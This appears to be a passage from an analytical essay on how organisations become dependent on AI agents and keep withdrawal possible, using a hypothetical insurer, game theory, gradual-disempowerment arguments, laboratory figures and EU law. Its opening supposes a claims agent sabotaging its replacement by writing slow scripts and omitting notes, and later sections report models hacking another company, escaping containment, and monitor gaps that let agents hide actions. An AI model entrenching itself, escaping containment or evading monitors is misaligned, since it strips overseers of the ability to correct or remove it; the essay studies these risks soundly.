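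If every script took about four hours, the notice made no difference and accident would be the better explanation. If only the copy facing a successor with different targets wrote scripts that took seven hours, the insurer should be worried, particularly if that copy had also left things out of its notes. This wouldn't establish where the behaviour came from, because the supplier might have trained it in. The agent might also recognise the experiment, though the insurer could make that less likely by making the notices look like its ordinary internal messages.

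### Where the comparison with people fails

Human experts are difficult to remove mostly because they act on something they want. Shleifer and Vishny's manager wants money, and Crozier's repairmen wanted to protect their privileges. An AI agent may want neither. It also has no legal standing, so it cannot claim unfair dismissal or insist on a notice period, although its supplier may have a contract that gives similar protection.

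The insurer can also copy the agent, which it could never do with an official, then run the copy on old claims and compare the copy's answers with the agent's reports. If it has the necessary access, it can read every message the agent has sent. Inspection has limits, since nobody can read the weights and the agent's written reasons may not be its real ones, but the insurer can repeat a test on a copy as often as it likes.

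Removing an AI agent is less final than dismissing a clerk, who may never come back. The company can keep a copy of the agent with its notes and restart it if the replacement fails, provided the supplier still offers the model. Managers who know this have less reason to put off trying a replacement.

People are easier to replace in one respect. Clerks take holidays, fall ill and retire, so their colleagues regularly find out what they can't do without them, and the organisation has to replace those who leave. The claims agent has run without a break for three years, so unless the managers arrange a period without it, they will first learn how the department copes without it when they need to remove it.

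## When competition makes withdrawal costly for every organisation

The insurer's managers have so far weighed the harm their agent does against the cost of replacing it, without considering competitors. But a competitor whose agent settles claims cheaply can charge lower premiums. If the insurer goes back to human handlers, it has to match those premiums at a loss or lose customers. Every insurer could end up keeping an agent it would rather restrain. Some researchers think this pressure, across whole economies, could leave people permanently unable to direct their own future.

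### Two insurers with the same problem

Suppose two insurers share a market, and each earns €10 million a year if neither uses an agent. An agent costs its owner €2 million a year in legal trouble and lost goodwill. An insurer that has an agent while its rival doesn't can undercut the rival and take customers worth €4 million. If both have agents, their savings go into lower premiums, so neither wins customers and both pay for the harm. The table gives yearly profits in millions of euros, with the insurer's first and the rival's second.

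| | Rival withdraws its agent | Rival keeps its agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer withdraws its agent | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| Insurer keeps its agent | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

The insurer earns €2 million more by keeping its agent, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both keep their agents and earn €8 million each, although each would earn €10 million if both withdrew them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

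The insurers face a dilemma only if the harm costs each of them something, but less than the €4 million at stake in customers. If the harm cost €5 million, an insurer would do better to withdraw its agent even if its rival didn't. If the agents did no harm, both insurers could keep them and be no worse off than if both had withdrawn.

Sometimes each insurer would withdraw its agent if it could be sure the other would too. Suppose an insurer with the only agent gains just €1 million, because it can't take on most of the customers who leave its rival. It then earns €9 million if it alone keeps its agent, but €10 million if both withdraw. Still, neither wants to be the only one without an agent.

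Two companies that compete year after year may be able to manage even a true dilemma. If both have withdrawn and one secretly brings its agent back, it gains €2 million a year until the rival notices and does the same. After that, it loses €2 million a year permanently. A company that discounts future profits at 10% a year would have to hide its agent for more than seven years to gain overall. This result doesn't hold if the company expects to drive its rival out of business first, because it would then avoid the later losses.

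The table also leaves out the customers, who suffer from wrongful refusals but gain from lower premiums when both insurers keep their agents. In ordinary price competition, shops would similarly earn more if they all kept prices high, but shoppers are better off because they don't. A dilemma between companies is therefore not always bad for everyone else.

### From companies to whole societies

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to governments and culture. They think people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, government and culture even if no AI system seized power and each system did what its owner asked.

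One argument is that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work, most wages would disappear and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. People would still vote and shop, but those in charge would have less reason to care what people wanted.

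In this account, competition drives the change, because companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that don't. AI systems are also easy to copy, and employers face fewer rules and taxes on them than on staff. Kulveit and colleagues add a pressure they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop training for work they expect AI to take over. A young person who expects agents to settle all insurance claims won't learn how to do it, which leaves insurers with even less choice about whether to use agents.

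The argument consists of six claims, and the support for them varies a good deal.

| Claim in Kulveit and colleagues | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, though not automatically | Two measurements from the US economy, and history |
| People keep them that way by deliberate choices and by being needed | History |
| Both influences weaken as AI replaces human work | Argued, with oil-rich states as a comparison |
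| AI will pursue existing harmful incentives more effectively | Argued |
| Trouble in one area spreads to the others | Historical examples, such as tobacco lobbying |
| People end up unable to influence outcomes, perhaps for good | Argued |

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. These figures show how much the economy relies on people today. But the labour share has stayed near 60% for over a century, through the arrival of tractors and computers, so it gives no sign that this reliance has begun to decline. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may compete with people at almost all mental work. That is a forecast, though it could turn out to be right.

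Oil-rich states are the closest thing to a test of the third claim. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But they still need human soldiers and officials, so the comparison could understate the danger.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make a shorter version of the argument, which they call "erosion of control". In their account, managers who refuse to rely on AI lose to competitors who use it. Work then speeds up until only more AI can keep pace, and people hand over larger decisions, from emails to whole supply chains. Each decision along the way looks sensible. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential services without risking collapse, and people no longer have the skills to run those services themselves. Armies can't remove it either, because a rival force that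 kept it would outmatch them. The paper offers no data for any of these steps.

They compare AI with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. I don't think the comparison supports their conclusion as strongly as they want. Societies have depended on electricity for generations and still regulate power companies, repair lines and close old plants. Dependence alone doesn't transfer control, and Weber pointed out that indispensable slaves held no power. Their argument also needs the point that AI systems, unlike power lines, make decisions, and that people gradually lose the ability to judge those decisions.

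### Who could still intervene

One objection is that owners can still dismiss a board and voters can still change the law, however much work AI does. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. Like the insurer, a parliament would then keep full formal control but have little effective control. But most governments still depend heavily on taxes from their citizens, so this answer applies to a later stage, and voters could use their power before then if they saw a reason to.

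Competition should make companies that lose control of quality fail, provided that customers notice the fault and only some companies have it. An insurer whose agent refuses honest claims will then lose customers to one whose agent pays them. But if every insurer's agent makes the same mistake, customers who leave will meet it again at the next company, and no insurer falls behind the others. Some harm is also profitable to the insurer, as when families pay to repair ruined floors themselves without complaining. Competition probably removes incompetent agents much more reliably than harmful ones.

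Regulators can change the incentives for every company at once. In the two-insurer example, a fine of €2.5 million a year for keeping an agent would make withdrawal the better choice whatever the rival did, so both insurers would withdraw and neither would pay the fine. This objection seems very strong for household insurance, because companies selling in the same country usually must follow the same rules.

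It is weaker for AI laboratories, which compete across borders. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary international halt to fail because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. A government may also have the power to act and choose not to. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules.

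Rival AI systems might also check each other. A customer's own AI assistant could read the policy, spot a wrongful refusal and write the complaint, which would make wrongful refusals more expensive for the insurer. Like a second system that checks the insurer's claims, the assistant would help only if it didn't share the agent's mistakes.

Kulveit and colleagues are sceptical of checks and balances on a larger scale, because using one institution to restrain another can just move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost their job, it repairs some of the economic damage, but those people then rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a harsher check, in which states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. That might deter a sudden bid for dominance, but it would do nothing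 about slow dependence, because states would not sabotage ordinary organisations for relying too much on their AI agents.

### How far laboratories rely on their own models

AI laboratories are a useful test of these arguments because they compete fiercely, get the newest models first and have begun to publish figures. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers still directed and reviewed much of this work. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

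A smaller survey gives a better idea of how much output a laboratory would lose by withdrawing its models. In March 2026, 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then a new model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. If that figure were accurate, a laboratory that gave up its models would lose three quarters of its output on that work while its rivals carried on. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. But people who had gone without practice might be slower without AI than they remember, which would make the loss larger. One employee had not written any code for about five months, and another said that when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

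Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, also gives figures on research. It rates the company's AI research and development work on a scale created by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels in between. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

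Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at a level where AI at least collaborated, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index behind these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The index measures how much of the work Claude does, not how badly the work would go without it. A laboratory that handed over a quarter of its tasks might be able to take them all back the next week, or it might be unable to take back the few that mattered most.

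Anthropic's oversight depends on software too. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A separate system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. No staff could read everything 30,000 agents do. This reliance on automated oversight fits the prediction by Hendrycks and colleagues that companies will need more AI to keep up with the AI they already have.

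Anthropic wants a way for laboratories around the world to pause together and verify that the others have paused, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). As in the insurers' example, verification would help because a company gains little by breaking an agreement if its rivals notice quickly. Nolan (2026) observed in Fortune that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion. A company near the front might like a pause that kept every company in its current position, which gives outsiders a reason to check the terms but doesn't make the argument for a pause wrong.

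### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice without waiting for its competitors. The first pause followed a July incident in which its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also worried that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by scored results) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, and many other jobs remained paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

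The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted both reinforcement learning and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models. So OpenAI apparently went 11 days without its most capable models for at least some internal work, though it could presumably still use older ones.

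These pauses count against any claim that competition has already made stopping impossible, but they fit the payoff table quite well. A laboratory whose models break into other companies risks lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, and OpenAI may have judged that this harm was worse than losing ground to its rivals for a few weeks. In that case it would pause regardless of what they did, like the insurer facing €5 million of harm.

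The pauses were also short. Anthropic says the length of task that AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. On that trend, a laboratory that stopped all work for 25 days, about as long as both pauses together, would fall about 15% behind, while one that stopped for a year would fall behind by a factor of eight. A short pause is therefore poor evidence about the effects of a long one. OpenAI probably lost less than 15%, because it kept some work going.

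OpenAI says that its security work brought "great cost and delays" to research, but doesn't give a sum. It says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. A rival that skipped monitoring could spend that computing power on research instead.

There is no clear sign that the pauses damaged sales. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The people who spoke to the reporters largely blamed the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. The pauses may have contributed to that model's problems, but the article doesn't mention the pauses. OpenAI had also stopped only training and some internal use, so customers kept its existing products,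 whereas an insurer that switches off its claims agent takes away something its customers already use.

Deciding to stop was also not enough on its own. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. In a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems, the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

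Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then repaired the flaws they found. It also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The pauses gave the company a chance to regain control, and it used part of that time to build safeguards that rely on AI.

### When many dependences become one

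If only one insurer can't do without its agent, it can hire experienced handlers from a competitor or pay another company to settle its claims for a few months. These options disappear if every insurer needs them at the same time.

Suppose ten insurers each have a 5% chance in any year of having to withdraw their agent. An insurer that does so needs 16 extra handlers, and 40 are available for hire, enough for two insurers. If the insurers use unrelated systems, three or more will have to withdraw in the same year only about 1.2% of the time, so there are almost always enough handlers. If all ten use the same model and the fault is in the model, they all have to withdraw together in 5% of years, and they need 160 handlers when only 40 are available. The average number of withdrawals is 0.5 a year in both cases, so a risk report that assessed each company separately would show no difference.

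Those 40 handlers may not be there either. If every insurer has run its claims through an agent for ten years, few people will have learned the work.

Different models don't remove the risk if they come from the same supplier. A bankruptcy, a government order or a change of terms would affect every customer at once. The Pentagon came close to this position with Claude, but other large suppliers were ready to replace it. If the supplier's rivals ran their models in the same data centres, customers might have no alternative.

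A simultaneous failure in household insurance would mean months of unpaid claims and considerable hardship. If payments, hospitals and food distribution failed together, the result could be catastrophic, because each would need the others in order to recover. Even then, people might rebuild. The permanent loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear requires something that keeps people from ever taking the work back. They have argued for that step but have not measured it.

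Companies can also share a weakness without knowing it. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by a great deal of web software. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code, The Straits Times reports. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released no new version at the time. Ten insurers could buy agents from ten different suppliers, and all ten agents could still use the same faulty tool.

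## How organisations keep withdrawal possible

A single insurer can do little about a flaw that every insurer's agent shares, but it can do much more about its dependence on its own agent if it starts while the agent is still working well. It needs an exit plan, a procedure for withdrawing a system while the work continues. The consultancy Control Risks suggests that leaders ask whether they can see, stop, reverse and substitute an AI system. The insurer can already stop its agent within a minute, so most of its preparations concern reversing and substituting it.

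### Records and rollback

If the insurer can read and export the agent's memory, a successor needs less time to catch up. In the worked example of replacement costs, good records shortened that time from twelve months to three and saved €450,000. To be that useful, the records must give the reason and approval for each exception and list every place where someone copied it. An employee can note this in a few minutes when the exception is made, but reconstructing it three years later may take days.

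An untested export may turn out to be useless. The files may be usable only in the supplier's own software, and habits trained into a model's weights don't export as text. Once a year the insurer could load the records into a different model and test it on old claims.

The insurer can also keep every version of the agent's instructions, notes and scripts, as software engineers do with their programs. If a rule added on Tuesday doubles the number of refusals, an engineer can restore Monday's version. This takes little extra work because engineers already have the tools.

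Rollback becomes less useful as time passes. Suppose a bad rule about water damage was added six months ago, and engineers and the agent have made 90 other changes since. If the insurer restores the old version, it loses all 90, including the correction about the roofing firm's invoices. The engineers would do better to remove only the bad rule, which they can do if they recorded each change separately and no later change relies on that rule. Restoring old instructions also won't bring back a model that the supplier has retired.

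A rollback is itself a change to a working system, and it can go wrong. In *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks*, Tuominen (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, reports that "IT change" was the root cause of 38% of the major incidents that banks reported in 2025. The figure covers every kind of IT and doesn't show what share of changes fail, but it is a good reason to practise a rollback on a copy of the system first.

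### A second supplier

A second supplier would make the insurer less dependent on the first, but the insurer would have to pay for two contracts and two sets of connections to its payment system. The Pentagon now has several suppliers to reduce its dependence on any one of them.

The second agent also needs real work to learn from. Suppose it gets one claim in ten, and the river valley produces thirty claims a year. It will soon be good at burst pipes, but it will see only about three claims a year from the valley. The insurer could give it more of the unusual claims, or give it the first agent's notes, which is cheaper but passes on the first agent's mistakes.

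Banks often have trouble switching suppliers. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) analyses the registers in which large banks list their outsourced work. At the end of 2023, 82% of the critical functions they had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to take back in-house, so banks could not easily do either for about 78% of their outsourced critical functions.

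However, "difficult" can mean many things. A year earlier, according to the ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024), banks had rated only 5% of such contracts impossible to move to another supplier and 20% impossible to bring back in-house. So most of these banks probably face high switching costs but are not completely trapped. The figures cover outsourcing in general, from payments to cloud computing, not AI agents in particular.

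A second agent doesn't help if it shares the first one's faults, or if managers decide they don't want an AI system to settle claims at all. In either case, the organisation needs people who can settle claims themselves.

### People who keep doing the work

The accountants at AccComp regained a lost skill by practising it, and an organisation can avoid much of the loss by keeping its staff in practice. Suppose the insurer receives 400 claims a week and a practised handler settles 20, so twenty handlers could do all the work. The insurer now has four. Employing eight instead, at €60,000 each, would cost an extra €240,000 a year.

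These handlers should get a random share of the claims. If they get only the difficult ones the agent passes on, they will become worse at judging ordinary damage, and if they get only the easy ones, they will never learn about the river valley. They should also decide each claim before they see the agent's answer. Even then, the safeguard will weaken if the experienced handlers retire and the insurer hires no juniors to learn from them.

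Extra handlers help less in a sudden withdrawal than one might expect. Suppose the insurer switches the agent off overnight and needs eight weeks of hiring to reach twenty handlers. After that, everyone works 20% overtime, so the department settles 480 claims and reduces the backlog by 80 each week.

| Preparation | Backlog after eight weeks | Weeks until the backlog is gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
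| Four handlers | 2,560 claims | 40 |
| Eight handlers | 1,920 claims | 32 |
| Eight handlers, and eight more from an outside firm after two weeks | 960 claims | 20 |

The table is based on the optimistic assumption that newcomers work at full speed from their first day. If handlers settled only 16 claims a week each, twenty of them working overtime would settle 384, and the backlog would never clear.

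The insurer can avoid most of this if it has time. The wrongful water-damage refusals are serious, but the agent could keep paying straightforward claims while the insurer hires people. An exit plan should therefore cover planned withdrawals and emergencies separately, because an emergency requires people who are available within days.

### Norsk Hydro without its computers

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees, had an emergency of this kind on 19 March 2019, when attackers encrypted many of its computers. It isolated its plants, shut down other systems to keep the damage from spreading, and switched to manual work where it could. The systems it lost handled things like orders and production data, and AI was not involved.

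According to a timeline BTW Media compiled from the company's updates, the energy and alumina businesses ran normally, and the units that make and roll metal kept going with more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shapes for customers, had the worst trouble.

| Date in 2019 | Output of Extruded Solutions |
| --- | --- |
| 21 March | About 50% of normal capacity |
| 26 March | 70–80% in three units, while the fourth, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill |
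| 28 March | 80–85% on average in those three units, 40–50% in Building Systems |
| 12 April | 85–90% of normal, measured by value created |

Two days after the attack, Norsk Hydro (2019) announced that experts from Microsoft and other companies had flown in to help restore its systems step by step. Office work took longer to recover than metal production. In early April most plants were producing almost normally, but invoices and reports were still late, and the company had to postpone its first-quarter results until June. By the middle of the year, operations were largely back to normal.

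In its earnings release, Norsk Hydro estimated that the cyberattack would cost it 650 to 750 million Norwegian kroner for 2019. *Cyber-attack on Hydro*, a later summary on its website, gives about 800 million, or roughly €80 million at the time. Much of the loss came from lost sales. The company recorded 712 million kroner in insurance compensation over two years.

Norsk Hydro's workers had used pen and paper, and retired employees who knew the old procedures came back to help. BTW Media sensibly treats this as a warning as well as a success, because a company can't rely on retired people forever. The insurer could perhaps still phone the clerk who agreed to the old customer benefit, but probably not in fifteen years. Norsk Hydro's staff managed simple orders by hand much better than complicated ones. Similarly, the insurer's staff would settle burst pipe claims by hand, but the more complicated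 river valley cases would have to wait.

Norsk Hydro only had to manage until its systems came back. An insurer that has stopped trusting its agent has a harder task, because it needs people or another system to take over for good. But the insurer can choose the date of the change and keep its records, while the attackers prevented Norsk Hydro from doing either.

### Klarna's return to hiring people

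Klarna, a Swedish payments company, may have chosen to reverse its use of AI. In December 2023 it stopped hiring anyone except engineers. Two months later it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected profit to improve by $40 million that year, and that the average conversation had fallen from 11 minutes to 2. The company compared the assistant's work to that of 700 full-time staff.

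In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring again so that customers could always talk to a person. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna was trying out employees who log in and work remotely, "in an Uber-type of setup". It hoped these employees would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced customer service agents.

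EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* called Klarna's change of strategy a sharp reversal. Kinney (2025), in *Bookmarks*, took Siemiatkowski's remark about "lower quality" to mean that the AI did worse work than people. CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* reported it as a remark about focusing too much on cost. That reading fits better, because he also said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation" factor. According to Finextra, Klarna said it was "evolving" its strategy.

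Later figures also suggest that Klarna did not cut back its use of the assistant. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that, by early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff. This is the company's own estimate, reported second-hand, but if it is roughly right, the assistant was doing more work after the supposed reversal than before it.

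Klarna therefore gave people a larger role and kept the AI. It could do so fairly easily because thousands of people were still answering its customers. The case suggests that a company whose people still do the work can shift work between them and the AI when it wants to, but it doesn't show that a company without such people could get them back.

### A withdrawal test for the claims agent

The insurer can test how it would cope by deliberately working without the agent. Banks already rehearse their recovery plans, which set out how they would survive serious financial trouble. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, compared these rehearsals in 2026. Banks that rehearsed mainly to satisfy their supervisors learned little and rarely followed up, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA report on recovery plans dry runs*. The insurer should therefore decide before the test what it will do if the result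 is bad.

For eight weeks, the insurer's software randomly sends 60 of each week's 400 claims to its four handlers. They work without the agent but with its exported records, as they would after a real withdrawal, while temporary staff answer the phones. That is few enough claims for the agent to take back if things go wrong. Any claim that has waited ten days goes back to the agent and counts as a failure, so that the experiment doesn't leave a family waiting two months for a repair.

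In the last week, administrators also switch the agent off completely for two days. Only this part of the test would reveal which other programs depend on it. The fraud team's checks, for example, depend on the agent but would keep working for the first seven weeks because it would still be running.

| Measure | How the insurer takes it | Result that stops further delegation |
| --- | --- | --- |
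| Backlog | Count test claims still waiting each Friday | More than 60, or any growth after week four |
| Time to recover | Use claims settled per handler per day to redo the forecast for a sudden withdrawal | More than 26 weeks |
| Error rate | An outside surveyor marks 200 test claims and 200 of the agent's, without knowing who decided which | Handlers' rate more than 10 percentage points above the agent's |
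| Rare exceptions | Mix in 20 old claims with known answers | Fewer than 15 correct |
| Hidden dependence | Switch the agent off for two days | Urgent payments stop for more than a day |

If each handler starts at 12 claims a week and improves by two every week, the backlog will peak at 16 claims and disappear in the fourth week. A much larger backlog would mean that the handlers have lost more skill than the managers thought, or that the records are no use.

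With 200 claims of each kind, the margin of error on the difference in error rates is between five and six percentage points, so the test can detect a large drop in quality but not a small one. The old claims are necessary because, if one claim in 1,000 involves the old customer benefit, there is only a 38% chance that the 480 test claims include one. The surveyor should also recheck the river valley's claims after six months.

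If the insurer misses any of these limits, it should give the agent no new kinds of work, such as setting premiums or choosing repairers, until it has fixed the cause and passed a second test. The agent can keep its present work. If missing a limit meant removing the agent, the managers would have to either ignore the bad result or carry out the withdrawal they had just failed to manage. Control Risks describes similar restraint at a software company, where the technology chief paused a trial of a customer-facing AI system before giving it more autonomy, because the system was rewarded for speed and might have avoided passing difficult cases to people.

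On the figures given earlier, the insurer would need 40 weeks to recover with four handlers, so it would fail the 26-week limit even if the handlers did well. It could pass by keeping eight handlers and contracting with an outside claims firm. The 26-week limit is only an example, and a hospital would need a far shorter one.

### What the law requires

For an insurer in the EU, the most relevant law is *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires these firms to have exit strategies for outside IT services that support critical or important functions. The strategies must plan for the supplier failing or its service getting worse.

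Exit plans must meet a high standard. According to Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), an exit must protect the firm's business, its compliance with regulation, and the continuity and quality of its service to clients. The plans must also be "sufficiently tested". The software company Codekeeper rightly singles out this phrase, because the other duties are largely paperwork. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* adds that a firm may have the legal right to end a service that is still "operationally immovable", which is the difference between formal and effective control. However, the article passes on the views of a company that sells help with DORA.

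Article 28 covers dependence on a supplier but not on the system itself. If the insurer ran the agent on its own computers, only DORA's more general continuity rules would apply.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The insurance uses on that list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so an agent that settles household claims probably falls outside Article 14.

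The EU Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch, and a hosted agent would probably count as such a service. The Act has applied since September 2025. As adopted, it limits the notice period to two months and normally gives the supplier 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if the supplier shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching. The customer can take its own data, including data generated by its use of the service, but not the supplier's trade secrets. The agent's notes should count as the customer's data. It is less clear whether fine-tuned weights do, because they combine the insurer's claims data with the supplier's model.

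None of these three provisions requires the insurer to keep employees who can settle a claim by themselves, or requires anyone to put what a model has learned in its weights into a form a successor could read. The duty to test under DORA comes closest, since a test of taking the work back in-house, if done honestly, would soon show that nobody could do it.

### Whether exit plans work when someone tries them

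Supervisors have found many weak plans. Tuominen reports that some banks are behind on renegotiating supplier contracts and continuity planning, and the ECB is sending inspectors to check. The German supervisor BaFin found recovery plans that were out of date or untested, according to a summary by the consultancy Thomas Murray (2026). Outside finance, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dutch central government entered the cloud ill-prepared* (2025) found that the government had not made the required risk assessments for two thirds of its main cloud services.

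The JFSC, which regulates financial firms in Jersey, examined eight firms and published its findings in July 2026. It judged compliance generally acceptable, but found that some contingency plans were inadequate or lacked evidence of regular testing. International Adviser reports that some firms could not explain what they would do if a supplier failed.

According to an article published by the trade association UK Finance, many firms struggle to show that they could leave a supplier suddenly and keep important services running. It mentions firms that don't know enough about which systems depend on which, and suppliers that won't share the details needed for a test. Some firms may not outsource anything more until they can show that they have tested exit plans. The article is its authors' opinion and includes no figures.

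All these findings concern whether firms had plans and had tested them, not how often a tested plan works, how long the exit takes or how many errors follow. A case such as Norsk Hydro's is more informative on those questions than an inspection, although it is only one case. According to the consultancy Management Solutions, the ECB also plans to examine how well banks could cope if their cloud services failed, and this may produce better evidence.

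### Whether the safeguards cost too much

These safeguards use up some of the money and time an organisation saves with an AI agent. The insurer's agent replaced sixteen handlers, saving €960,000 a year before the cost of the agent itself. Suppose good records cost €20,000 a year, the second supplier €100,000, the annual test €70,000 and the four extra handlers €240,000. Together they would take €430,000, or about 45% of the saving. A competitor without these safeguards can charge lower premiums until something goes wrong.

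The objection is strongest against the extra handlers. If there is a 5% chance each year of an emergency withdrawal, the handlers would have to save €4.8 million in each emergency to justify their cost by that saving alone. Shortening the recovery from 40 weeks to 32 is unlikely to be worth that much to a household insurer.

But the handlers are useful in ordinary years too. Because they decide a random share of claims without seeing the agent's answers, they would soon start paying the kind of water-damage claims the agent refuses, and someone could notice the difference. In the earlier example, those refusals cost the insurer €800,000, or about €267,000 a year over three years, which is slightly more than the four handlers cost. If the handlers exposed one such fault early, the savings could cover most of their wages.

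The records and the test cost much less, and writing down the reasons for the agent's exceptions doesn't reduce its speed or knowledge. The insurer could start with these two, for €90,000 a year, and use the test results to decide how many handlers to keep and whether it needs a second supplier.
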